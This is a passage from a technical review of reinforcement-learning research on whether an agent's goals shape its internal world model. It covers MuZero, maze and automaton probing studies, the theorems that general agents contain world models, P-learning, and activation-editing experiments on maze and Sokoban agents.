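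Planning suffered as a result. He et al. removed the policy prior from the agents' search, so that it started with no preference among moves, and replaced the value network with random play inside the model. This search failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. The policy prior normally keeps the search to moves that the agent has often made, for which its model is more accurate.

The agents' models may have evaluated unfamiliar policies poorly because training on value left out information needed to evaluate them. But the agents had also seldom seen what those policies would lead to. This is a form of directed sensing, since an agent's goal determines where it goes and so what data it learns from. A model trained to predict every pixel of the same games might have the same weakness. He and colleagues leave that comparison to future work, so their finding can't be attributed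 to the training objective alone.

To examine MuZero's hidden states, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained it on five games, alongside a decoder network that redraws the board or screen from the hidden state. The decoder drew the stones in Go accurately, but it left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. Its drawings were worse for positions from early in training, which the finished agent no longer encountered, and for positions imagined many moves ahead.

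Reward is unlikely to have led the network to drop the ball that is missing from the decoder's images, since the agent scored about 359 points in Breakout, which would be hard without tracking the ball. Learning to draw the ball may have reduced the decoder's error only slightly, because the ball covers only a few pixels. Unlike the original MuZero's training, this training also penalized the decoder's errors, which encouraged the hidden states to carry visual detail.

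The clearest evidence of a model keeping value information and losing the rest comes from Gomoku, in which a player wins by placing five stones in a row. MuZero's search often continues past the end of the game because nothing in its model stops it. Guei and colleagues found that the decoded boards for these impossible positions became blurry, but the values stayed accurate for about ten more imagined moves, so the hidden state still carried information about who had won after it stopped representing a recognisable board.

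### One maze and two ways to learn it

Equal value is a loose criterion for treating two states as the same. *Bisimulation* is a much stricter one. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every group C of bisimilar states,

r(s,a) = r(t,a) and P(C|s,a) = P(C|t,a),

where P(C|s,a) is the probability that the action leads from s into the group. The same action must therefore bring the same reward from both states and lead to equivalent places.

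Bisimulation misses obvious symmetries, as *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) shows with a grid of four squares. The goal is at the top right. An agent at the bottom right has to go up, and an agent at the top left has to go right. The two squares are mirror images, but they aren't bisimilar, because "up" reaches the goal from only one of them. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual formal description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. An *MDP homomorphism* maps states and actions to others in a way that preserves the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Because it allows actions to be relabelled as well as states, swapping "up" with "right" and "down" with "left" makes the mirrored squares equivalent.

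| Pair of squares | Equal value | Bisimilar | Equivalent under the homomorphism | Share a best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left and bottom right | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bottom left and bottom right | No | No | No | Yes |

Halvagal and colleagues asked which of these groupings appear inside trained networks. They simulated a labyrinth from an earlier study of mice, in which reaching the goal takes six two-way choices, and gave two networks a view of it from above. The networks had the same layers up to the output. One learned by *DQN*, a value-based method that estimates the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. The other learned by *PPO*, a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely if they turn out well, and estimates values only to help with this. Both learned to solve the maze.

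The researchers then recorded each network's activations for every place in the maze, subtracted the average, and measured how closely the activations for each pair of places pointed in the same direction. In the DQN network, places equivalent under the homomorphism had similar activations, but places that shared a best action did not. The PPO network had the opposite pattern.

The two groupings overlapped little enough for the comparison to be useful. Only 2.4 percent of all pairs were equivalent under the homomorphism, while 30 percent shared a best action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62 percent also shared a best action, so a network that groups places by symmetry will appear to group them slightly by action too. But only 5 percent of the pairs that shared a best action were equivalent, so the reverse does not hold. The PPO network's grouping by action therefore can't be a by-product of symmetry.

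The difference could also have come from the training data. DQN learns from stored experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To test this, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA(n), which estimates values, like DQN, but learns from its current policy, like PPO. They used a smaller labyrinth with random starting places and retrained the other two networks on it. The SARSA(n) network grouped places by symmetry. This makes the learning objective the most likely cause of the difference, although the study did not test other value-based and policy-gradient methods.

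All three networks had the same goal, so the goal can't explain why their representations differed. Reward affected each network through the particular quantity it was trained to compute. To predict what a reward-trained agent encodes, we need to know what it earned points for and whether it had to output values or only actions.

The experiment is limited as evidence of selection in two ways. First, places in this labyrinth that are equivalent under the homomorphism also have equal values, so the DQN network may have grouped places by value without capturing the symmetry. Second, the grouped places had similar activations, but not necessarily identical ones, so a probe might still have distinguished them. If so, the networks had only made some differences larger than others.

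The pattern was weaker in simpler and more complex games. In a pole-balancing task, both networks grouped states by action, but only DQN also gave mirror-image states similar activations. In Pong, DQN did so only slightly. Halvagal and colleagues also trained networks on one Atari game and then moved them to another. Compared with training from scratch, DQN's average score improved in four of six pairings, stayed the same in one, and fell by half in the move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the axis of symmetry changes. PPO's average score fell in five of the six. Each average comes from only three runs, and the researchers note that they have shown a correlation between symmetry and transfer but not a causal link.

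They also described a small labyrinth in words to a language model, Qwen2.5-72B. The model's activations grouped places by best action however the description was written, but grouped places clearly by symmetry only when they drew the maze as a tree in the text. The goal and the maze stayed the same, so the layout of a prompt can determine which structure is prominent in a network's activations.

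### Failing to learn a state that matters

An agent loses no reward by treating two places of equal value as the same, as long as its goal doesn't change. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies cases in which the missing information would have earned more reward. Its tasks use finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. For example, one automaton is in its "even" state when it has read an even number of 1s and in its "odd" state otherwise. At each step, either the agent or chance picks the next symbol. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and earns one point if the automaton ends in an accepting state, which in this example is "even".

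Because Allchin knows the automaton, he can calculate the best possible play. If q is the state, n the number of steps left and p the probability that the agent controls a step, the chance of success is

V(q,n) = p·max_a V(q_a, n−1) + (1−p)·mean_a V(q_a, n−1),

where q_a is the state after symbol a, and V(q,0) is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other. With p = 0.5, the best player of the even-or-odd task wins 75 percent of the time. It can always put things right if it controls the last symbol, and otherwise it wins half the time. Random play wins 50 percent, which is 0.67 of the best possible. Scoring reward on this scale makes an agent that has learned nothing easy to recognise.

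Allchin then trained a probe to read the true state from each agent's activations. He also trained the same kind of recurrent network, which has a memory for past symbols, to report the state directly. It did so almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity did not explain an agent's low probe score. An agent has a *perception gap* if its network could represent the state but training did not lead it to do so. It has a *planning gap* if the probe can read the state but the agent still plays poorly.

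Reward alone is not enough to tell whether an agent encodes the task's state. In a task based on the check digits of product barcodes, the agent earned far less than the best player, and the probe did little better than guessing the most common state. In a task where the sequence had to end in 1000, the agent earned only 0.41 of the best possible reward, but the probe beat guessing the most common state by 62 percentage points. Allchin tested whether agents use a state that the probe can read by steering the activations towards a different state in a similar task and checking whether the agent changed its action accordingly. It did so in 4 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4 to 7 percent when the activations were steered in a random direction.

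Whether an automaton was a *permutation automaton* predicted perception gaps before any training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. The even-or-odd automaton is an example, since a 1 swaps its states and a 0 leaves them alone. The agent has to keep track of the whole sequence. By contrast, if the state depends only on the last symbol, each new symbol makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Allchin tested 153 new automata with five training runs each.

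| | Perception gap | Planning gap | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 other automata | 20 | 13 | 17 |

He counted a perception gap when the probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. Changing this threshold or using a more flexible probe made little difference to the results. He deliberately included many hard automata, so the proportions aren't estimates of how common such failures are. All seven automata that he derived from records of real office and hospital processes were of the other kind, and agents could learn them.

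Agents probably learn permutation automata so badly from reward because it arrives only at the end. If an agent makes the count even early in a sequence, a single random symbol later makes even and odd equally likely regardless, so the final reward carries no information about the early action. Allchin proved that, for an agent that does not yet react to later symbols, the learning signal from an early action in this task shrinks at least as fast as pˢ, where s is the number of steps that follow. With p = 0.5 and ten steps, pˢ is less than a thousandth. An agent can avoid this limit by reacting to the symbols, but it first has to learn to do so.

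These gaps are mostly failures to learn, not cases of an agent sensibly ignoring what it doesn't need. Half of the 106 agents with a perception gap earned no more than 0.48 of the best possible reward, and only two earned 0.85 or more. Allchin also merged states that were interchangeable for the best player and rescored the networks, and every classification stayed the same. More training sometimes closes the gap. On a three-state counter, giving a weak learning method five times as much training raised the reward from 0.51 to 0.95 of the best possible, and the probe's advantage over the baseline from 2 to 34 percentage points. The same extra training did not help on the even-or-odd task.

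### Adding a prediction loss

If reward provides too little information about the state, the network can also be trained to predict what it will observe. This *prediction loss* does not depend on which outcomes earn points. Allchin tried it on a five-state counter that was hard for agents. He added a symbol to each step that either identified the new state or was random, and trained the network to predict it.

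| Extra symbol | Prediction loss | Reward relative to best play | Probe's advantage in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always random | Yes | 0.50 | 14 |
| Identifies the state 10% of the time | No | 0.90 | 38 |
| Identifies the state 10% of the time | Yes | 0.93 | 47 |

Most of the improvement came from the more informative observations. With the prediction loss, the network did as well as one that Allchin trained to predict the true state. The loss helped most on sequences much longer than those in training, where the reward rose from 0.61 to 0.80. It didn't help when the extra symbol was always random. Predicting the ordinary symbols didn't help on two other tasks either, because many of those symbols are random regardless of the state. A network can learn about the state from a prediction loss only if the state affects what the network has to predict.

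The remedy also has a drawback, because a network that must reconstruct everything it observes uses capacity on irrelevant detail. Tian and colleagues note that backgrounds easily distract such methods. Guei and colleagues found no clear trend in MuZero's play when they varied the weight that training gave to reconstructing the board or screen. The additional knowledge may be of little use to an agent whose goal never changes.

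Language models learn by prediction before any training on reward, and Allchin's trial with a small one, Qwen2.5-3B, suggests that this can lead them to encode a task's state before reward training begins. On short sequences from a seven-state counter, a probe read the state with 87 percent accuracy before reward training, compared with 14 percent by chance. In one later run, the reward fell well below that of random play, but the probe still reached 78 percent, so the poor play did not come from a loss of information about the state. On longer sequences from other counters, the model initially encoded the state much less well.

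### Errors that lean in one direction

A goal causes distortion only if it pushes errors in a particular direction. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) describe something close to this in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*. They analysed MuZero's training method as applied to models that predict by drawing one of several possible outcomes at random.

Suppose a muddy lump is equally likely to turn out to be gold, worth 10, or brass, worth 0. An accurate model would predict each outcome half the time. Training compares the value of the predicted outcome with that of a real lump, so the accurate model is wrong half the time by 10, and its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts something worth 5 has an average squared error of only 25. In general, the expected loss is

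(error in the average value)² + (variance of the model's predicted values) + (variance of the real values).

A model can reduce the middle term by predicting less variety than the world contains, so training favours a model that is too certain about the future.

This error is systematic, and the reward influences which outcomes it affects, because only differences in value count. But it pulls the predictions towards the average, so it doesn't make the robot expect more gold, or more brass if brass earned the points instead. Voelcker and colleagues remove the error by subtracting an estimate of the middle term from the loss without changing the reward, which shows that the method causes the error, not the goal. The original MuZero avoids it because its model predicts a single outcome for each action.

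The errors that Guei and colleagues measured in MuZero's imagined values offer little more support for distortion. In Go, the values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging over many imagined positions cancelled much of the error. In Pong, the errors seemed to go consistently in one direction, but the analysis does not establish which. Even if the values were always too high, MuZero would be overestimating future reward, and it could still represent the ball and paddles correctly.

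None of these experiments shows that a goal distorted an agent's representation of the world, but they were poorly suited to detecting such a distortion. Halvagal and colleagues gave all their labyrinth networks the same goal. Allchin varied the tasks, but he did not reward different outcomes in the same automaton to see whether the agents' errors changed direction. He also fitted a new probe to each network, which could have hidden a uniform shift.

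## Does training on many goals free an agent's world model from any one of them?

An agent with one goal can treat places of equal value as the same, but each additional goal may give it a reason to tell them apart. Researchers have examined how much an agent with many goals must know about its environment, inferring this from either its choices or the values it has learned.

### A theorem about general agents

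Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They consider environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other and always knows which state it is in. They define a *world model* as an estimate of P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, for every state and action. It therefore describes how the world changes but doesn't identify its current state.

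A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the charger and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random, but they assume nothing about its architecture, its training or whether it plans.

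An observer can then estimate each probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the error bound is 0.072 at depth 101 and 0.036 at depth 401. The bound is also tighter for more competent agents. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, although for rare events the error can still be large compared with P.

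### Reading probabilities from choices

The observer obtains the estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that each time the gold robot tries to cross a slippery log, it succeeds with probability 0.3. The observer gives it a ten-attempt goal that it can achieve either by crossing at most r times or by crossing more than r times. The two options begin with different moves, so the robot's first move shows which one it has chosen.

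When r is 2, the chance of at most two crossings is 38 percent, so the robot should bet on more than two. When r is 3, the chance of at most three crossings is 65 percent, so it should switch to betting on at most three. An observer who sees the robot switch at this point can infer that P is between about 0.26 and 0.35. With 100 attempts, the range would narrow to between 0.296 and 0.306. A less competent robot might switch slightly too early or too late, making the estimate less precise.

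This avoids the usual difficulty of telling beliefs from desires by looking at choices. The observer sets the goal, and both options achieve it equally well, so the robot can't be choosing a less likely option for a larger prize. But the method only works if the robot is pursuing the goal it was given. If earlier training left it with a preference for one of the two opening moves, the observer would mistake that preference for a belief about the log.

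Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that acts competently by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same bets then reveal the agent's model, including its errors. In principle, an observer could use them to check whether a robot that wants gold overestimates its chance of crossing a log to reach it.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. To cross the log now, the robot needs to know which action gives it the best chance, but not how good that chance is. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

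They also tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees for these agents. The average error still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents mastered deeper goals.

### Where the guarantee stops

The assumption that the agent always knows its state excludes the main question about perception. A robot could know exactly how often it crosses the log and still mistake every scrap of brass for gold. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents to choose at random. The theorem still holds if the failure rate is below one half, but it doesn't require the agent to perceive much. For the goals used in the proof, the best agent places its bet and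 then wanders at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs to know the probability when it places the bet, but it can achieve the goal without noticing that it has.

Cifuentes points out that an agent with goals about what it observes could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav show in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that such an agent must still encode a model that predicts its observations, if it can repeatedly start over.

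It is also unrealistic to expect an agent to be equally competent at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that any agent that plays less than optimally will fall below any fixed standard on some deep enough goal, because small failures multiply across steps. An agent that does each step 99 percent as well as the best possible agent will succeed less than 1 percent as often on a goal with 500 steps.

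Lu and colleagues therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a transition, its choices imply an accurate estimate for that transition. If it does badly, its choices don't reveal whether it has a wrong model or plans badly with a right one, because an observer can construct a false model of the world in which the same choices would have been competent.

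In a maze with 625 cells, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at transitions that had passed the test, but it often went in circles when a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed. The agent planned with an explicit model built from limited experience, so the gaps in its knowledge are not evidence that its goals led it to leave anything out.

### Running the Bellman equation backwards

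Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from an agent's learned values. A *Q-value* Q(s,a,g) is the agent's estimate of the value of taking action a in state s while pursuing goal g. The *Bellman equation* relates this value to those of the states that may come next:

Q(s,a,g) = E[r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)].

Here r(s′,g) is the reward for arriving in s′, V(s′,g) is the value of being there, and the average is over the next states that the action might lead to. In ordinary Q-learning, the environment determines the next states, and the agent adjusts its Q-values until the two sides of the equation agree. In *P-learning*, Letcher and colleagues instead hold the Q-values fixed and adjust a guess about the dynamics until the two sides agree as closely as possible. This requires the agent's values, policy and rewards, but no new data from the environment.

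Suppose the robot moves around a ring of four places, A, B, C and D, in clockwise order. The nugget is at A and the charger is at B. Reaching either one earns a point and ends the trip, and γ is 0.9. The table shows what the right-hand side of the equation would be if a move led to each place.

| Next place | Goal: nugget at A | Goal: charger at B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.9 |
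| D | 0.9 | 0.81 |

The robot has learned that moving clockwise from C is worth 0.9 when its goal is the nugget and 0.81 when its goal is the charger. From the first value, we can infer only that the move leads to B or D, which are equally far from the nugget. The second value rules out B, so the move leads to D. The charger values alone wouldn't be enough for every move either, since A and C are equally far from the charger. With both values, we can tell where any of the moves leads, because each place has a different pair.

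The learned values do not have to be exact. If they were 0.88 and 0.83, they would differ by a total of 0.04 from the values for D and by 0.14 from those for C, the next closest match. Choosing the closest match would still give D, the right answer, so a model can be more accurate than the values it comes from.

Chance makes the dynamics harder to identify. If the robot sometimes slipped, so that the same move led to B or D with equal probability, the move's values would be 0.9 and 0.905. But those values would also fit a move that led to A 10 percent of the time, to B 40 percent, to C 11 percent and to D 39 percent. More goals would add equations that rule out such alternatives. Letcher and colleagues proved that, in a finite environment with chance, it is enough to have as many suitable goals as there are states to identify the dynamics. Fewer are needed if each move can lead to only a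 few states.

They also asked whether an observer could work out an environment's dynamics from a single goal, given the values for many policies and discount factors. In some environments, even the values for every policy and every discount factor do not determine the dynamics.

### Four rooms, an arm and a car

Letcher and colleagues first tested P-learning in FourRooms, a grid world with 68 open cells. They extracted a model from each agent, trained a new policy entirely inside that model, and tried the policy on goals the agent had never pursued.

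| Version of FourRooms | Effect of a move | Training goals | Reward on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always goes the chosen way | 1 | The best possible |
| Windy | Goes the chosen way half the time, otherwise to either side | 4 | Within about 1% of the best |
| Teleporting | Normal, except that four cells send the agent to a random place in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of the best |

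The first two results depended on some help. In the deterministic version, Letcher and colleagues subtracted a different random amount from the reward for each cell, so the single goal gave the agent a reason to distinguish all the cells, which an ordinary goal would not have done. In the windy version, they supplied the fact that a move can only reach a neighbouring cell or leave the agent in place. The teleporting version is more impressive, since the theory guarantees success there only with 68 goals.

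They then trained agents to move the fingertip of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, to four positions. The agents' value estimates were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. One reason may be that the Bellman equation compares the agent's values with one another. If all the values were too high by c, the two sides of the equation would differ by only (1 − γ)c, which is a hundredth of c at the discount factor in this experiment. So an accurate extracted model doesn't show that the agent's values are unbiased.

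Policies trained inside the extracted model were close to optimal on three new kinds of goal: a more distant fingertip position, a particular set of joint angles and a particular speed of rotation. None of the original rewards depended directly on speed, but speed affects later rewards, as it did in the control problem that Tian and colleagues studied. P-learning could not recover a feature that affected neither the movement nor any of the rewards, such as the colour of the arm.

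Letcher and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' networks, comparing 42 designs with ten training runs each. Designs that earned more reward almost always yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. Larger networks may have learned better values, which would improve both the agent's choices and any model extracted from those values, so the correlation doesn't show that better models caused the better performance.

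Their most relevant test for distortion used MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. They trained one kind of agent to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities. The models they extracted from the two were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The two models therefore had mostly the same errors, whereas the errors should have differed if each kind of goal had distorted the agent's model in its own way.

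The shared errors presumably came from something the two procedures had in common. They may have come from the extraction method, which in both cases fitted the same kind of network and started from the guess that the car hardly moves. This method might also have hidden small differences between the agents. The goals were also more similar than they seem, because velocity is the rate at which position changes. Agents with goals not connected in this way would provide a stronger test.

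### Recoverable is not the same as stored

A surveyor could draw a map from a chart of the distances between enough towns, but the chart itself contains no map. Similarly, an agent's Q-values could be enough to derive a world model without containing one. On the ring, the robot needs only a table of 16 numbers, one for each combination of place, direction and goal. No entry records that moving clockwise from C leads to D. P-learning infers this by comparing entries, which the robot never has to do.

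The difference matters when the world or the goal changes. If a rockfall blocks the path from C to D, a robot with a separate model can correct one entry and plan new routes to both the nugget and the charger. A robot with only a table of values has to correct every value that relied on the path, one goal at a time. A new goal poses a similar problem. The original agents in the Reacher experiment never pursued a velocity. Letcher and colleagues extracted a model from them and trained a new policy in it, but the experiment does not show that the agents could have used that information themselves.

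Richens and colleagues accept a similar limit. Their theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that the agent's activations must encode the model too, because the network computes its choices from them. But each choice about the log shows only whether the probability is above or below some level. The observer estimates the probability by combining many choices made under different goals, and no single activation has to contain that estimate. Researchers have to examine and change an agent's activations to find out whether it has a distinct world representation that it uses for all its goals.

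### What one agent's values reveal

A single reward that covers many tasks can also teach an agent a lot about its environment. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earned one point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost a tenth of a point when its health rose or fell. The researchers then edited individual features of a scene and recorded how the agent's estimate of future reward changed.

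In Crafter, a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 scenes from just before the agent collected its first diamond and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6 percent of cases, the agent gave the highest value to the original scene. It passed a similar test for iron and a stone pickaxe in 87.7 percent of cases, and it valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3 percent.

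A network that added one bonus for a diamond and another for a pickaxe would also pass the first test. This explanation is unlikely, because extra items usually lowered the agent's estimates. When the researchers gave a scene the inventory from a later stage of the same game, the agent's estimate fell for both early and late scenes in 89.1 percent of 10,000 games. The agent has no memory, but a full inventory indicates that it has already collected most of the available points.

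The network had therefore probably learned that the diamond and the pickaxe matter in combination. But the agent was about to collect the diamond in all these scenes, so the test shows only that it could recognise an imminent reward, not that it could predict what the world would look like afterwards. The researchers did not recover a model of the dynamics.

The inventory shortcut also caused errors. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, but the agent typically gave a lower value to a scene with stone and a wood pickaxe than to the same scene without the pickaxe. The explanation is that the game awards points for each achievement only once. Like the errors in MuZero's imagined values, this is an error about future reward and not necessarily about what is in the scene.

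### One representation for every reward

Some researchers try to make an agent's knowledge independent of its goals by training it before it has any. In *forward-backward representation learning*, the agent explores without reward and learns two functions. F(s,a,z) is a list of numbers that summarises the future after action a in state s, if the agent then behaves in a style labelled z. B(s,a) is a list of the same length for each state and action that might occur in that future. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a measure of how often that state and action will occur. When somebody supplies a reward r, the agent computes

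z = E[B(s,a)r(s,a)]

and acts in the corresponding style, without further training.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) proved in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact version needs lists with at least as many entries as there are combinations of state and action. That means 272 entries for FourRooms and infinitely many for an arm that moves continuously. With fewer entries, some nonzero reward will produce a z of zero, and the agent will treat it as if there were nothing to gain. Doubling that reward doubles the error in the agent's value estimates, so the error can be arbitrarily large.

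So a representation of limited size can still favour some goals over others, even if the agent learned it without a goal. The proof applies only to representations that multiply two lists in this way. A separately stored model of the dynamics might take much less space. Letcher and colleagues cite a result that, in some environments, a description of the dynamics can be exponentially shorter than a description of the best values. But the agent would then have to plan each time it received a new goal.

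Zheng and colleagues also propose a less ambitious method, which learns about the future under one fixed way of behaving and then improves on that behaviour once for each new reward. Across ten simulated control tasks, it performed 24 percent better on average than the original method when given a new reward without further training. It is not guaranteed to find the best behaviour for every reward, and what it learns about the future still depends on how the agent behaved when it collected its data.

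## Can a goal be told apart from a belief inside a trained agent?

Letcher and colleagues could extract a world model from an agent's values, but this didn't show whether the network itself keeps such a model separate from its goals. Several experiments address this more directly by editing an agent's activations and recording how its behaviour changes.

### A mouse that heads for the corner

An early example is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied a network that steers a simulated mouse towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five block of squares in the maze's top right corner, and the network earned reward only for reaching the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the empty corner.

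The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the two. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, and a prediction from three distances raised this to 82.4 percent. One of these, the straight-line distance to the cheese, helped predict the choice even among paths of equal length, although it does not affect how soon the mouse could get there. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. But the network might also register distant cheese less strongly, which would be a limit on its perception.

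*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a common way to tell a goal from a habit. Experimenters move the water that a rat has learned to find in a maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, they infer that it was pursuing a goal. The simulated mouse partly fails this test, since it sometimes goes to the corner even though the network's image of the maze shows the cheese somewhere else. But it can reach the corner in mazes it has never seen, so it isn't repeating a fixed series of moves. It seems to have learned two preferences, one for cheese and one for the corner.

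About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the layout of the maze. Eleven of them track the position of the cheese. To check whether the network uses these eleven, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they carry a little other information.

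The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a large positive number. The mouse often went to the place in the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

### Direction of fit

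The edit might have changed either where the network represents the cheese as being or where the mouse is trying to go. Philosophers distinguish beliefs from goals by their *direction of fit*. In an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man shops with a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. Suppose both lists say "butter" but the basket contains margarine. The shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should correct his list. A belief ought to fit the world, as the detective's list should fit the basket, whereas an agent with a goal tries to make the world fit the goal, as the shopper does with his list.

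Since there is no cheese at that place, the edited activation is false if it is a belief. A goal can't be false, but the mouse fails at it if it never gets there.

A single internal state may also be both a goal and a belief. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in the 1990s that many simple representations describe and direct at once. She called them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A honeybee's dance, for example, indicates where the nectar is and also sends other bees there. The bees don't need a separate desire for nectar to act on the dance, because they respond to it in the same way each time. An animal needs a purely descriptive representation when it has to use the same fact for different goals. If it sometimes wants to drink and sometimes wants to stay dry, it does better to represent the water's location separately from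 what it currently wants.

The maze network was in the same situation as the bees. Throughout training, the cheese's location was useful only for getting to the cheese. An activation that meant "cheese here, so come here" would have earned as much reward as a separate belief and goal.

### How to separate the two readings

Mini and colleagues also recorded the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese, and subtracted it from the activations while the mouse was moving. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse then behaved just as it did without cheese. They interpret this as hiding the cheese from the network. But a mouse that could see the cheese and had no interest in it would behave the same way.

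Two further results fit a belief somewhat better than a goal. Adding the difference, instead of subtracting it, did not make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese. This makes sense if the network had already registered the cheese, whereas a stronger desire should have had some effect. The difference taken from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, so it can't be a general desire for cheese, though it could still be an instruction to go to that place.

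An edit that drew the mouse towards the corner is equally ambiguous. The researchers made it by opening a path to a higher point in the corner and recording how the network's activations changed. They suggest that adding this change to the activations raises the priority of going to the corner. But because the edit was derived from altering the maze, it may instead make the network represent a path that isn't there.

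A better test would need a second task that also depends on the position of the cheese. For example, the colour of a border around the maze could indicate whether the mouse should reach the cheese or keep away from it. Researchers could train a network on both tasks and then make the same edit under each border colour.

| What the edited activation means | Border says "reach the cheese" | Border says "avoid the cheese" |
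|---|---|---|
| The cheese is here | The mouse goes to the edited place | The mouse keeps away from it |
| Go here | The mouse goes to the edited place | The mouse goes to the edited place |

Mini and colleagues did not run such a test, because the networks they examined had only learned to reach cheese. Training on both tasks would also push a network to separate position from goal, so the result might not apply to the original mouse. Researchers could stay closer to the original by freezing the layers up to the 11 channels and retraining only the later ones to avoid cheese. If the edit then drove the mouse away, the same activation would be serving two opposite goals, which would show that it could be used as a plain fact about the cheese's position, even if the original network may never have used it that way.

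### Belief, plan and goal in Sokoban

Researchers can look for more inside agents that plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward, without a separate model for predicting the effects of its moves.

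The researchers trained probes to read two facts about each square from the network's activations: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Either answer could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do. When they made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate as the network kept computing.

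Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans in 200 puzzles where it could walk a short or a long route, and in 200 more where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and also added the direction for the first move of the long route. Depending on which layer they edited, the agent walked the long route in 90 to 99 percent of puzzles and pushed the box along the long route in 56 to 81 percent. Adding random directions of similar size had this effect in at most 34 percent of puzzles.

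An edit counted as successful only if the agent also solved the puzzle, so the agent kept its goal of getting the boxes onto the targets while its plan changed. It is less clear whether its beliefs stayed the same. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the label for a wall is always "never", and the direction for "never" might partly mean "wall". In that case, the edit could have worked by making the short route seem blocked. Using another probe to read the positions of the walls before and after the edit would help test this.

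*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines each channel of a similar network. Of the 96 channels, 59 held planned paths and eight mainly marked the positions of targets, boxes or the agent. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent.

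The network builds a plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and remove it. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The weights that extend a path to the next square encode where a push would move a box, so they contain part of a model of the game's rules.

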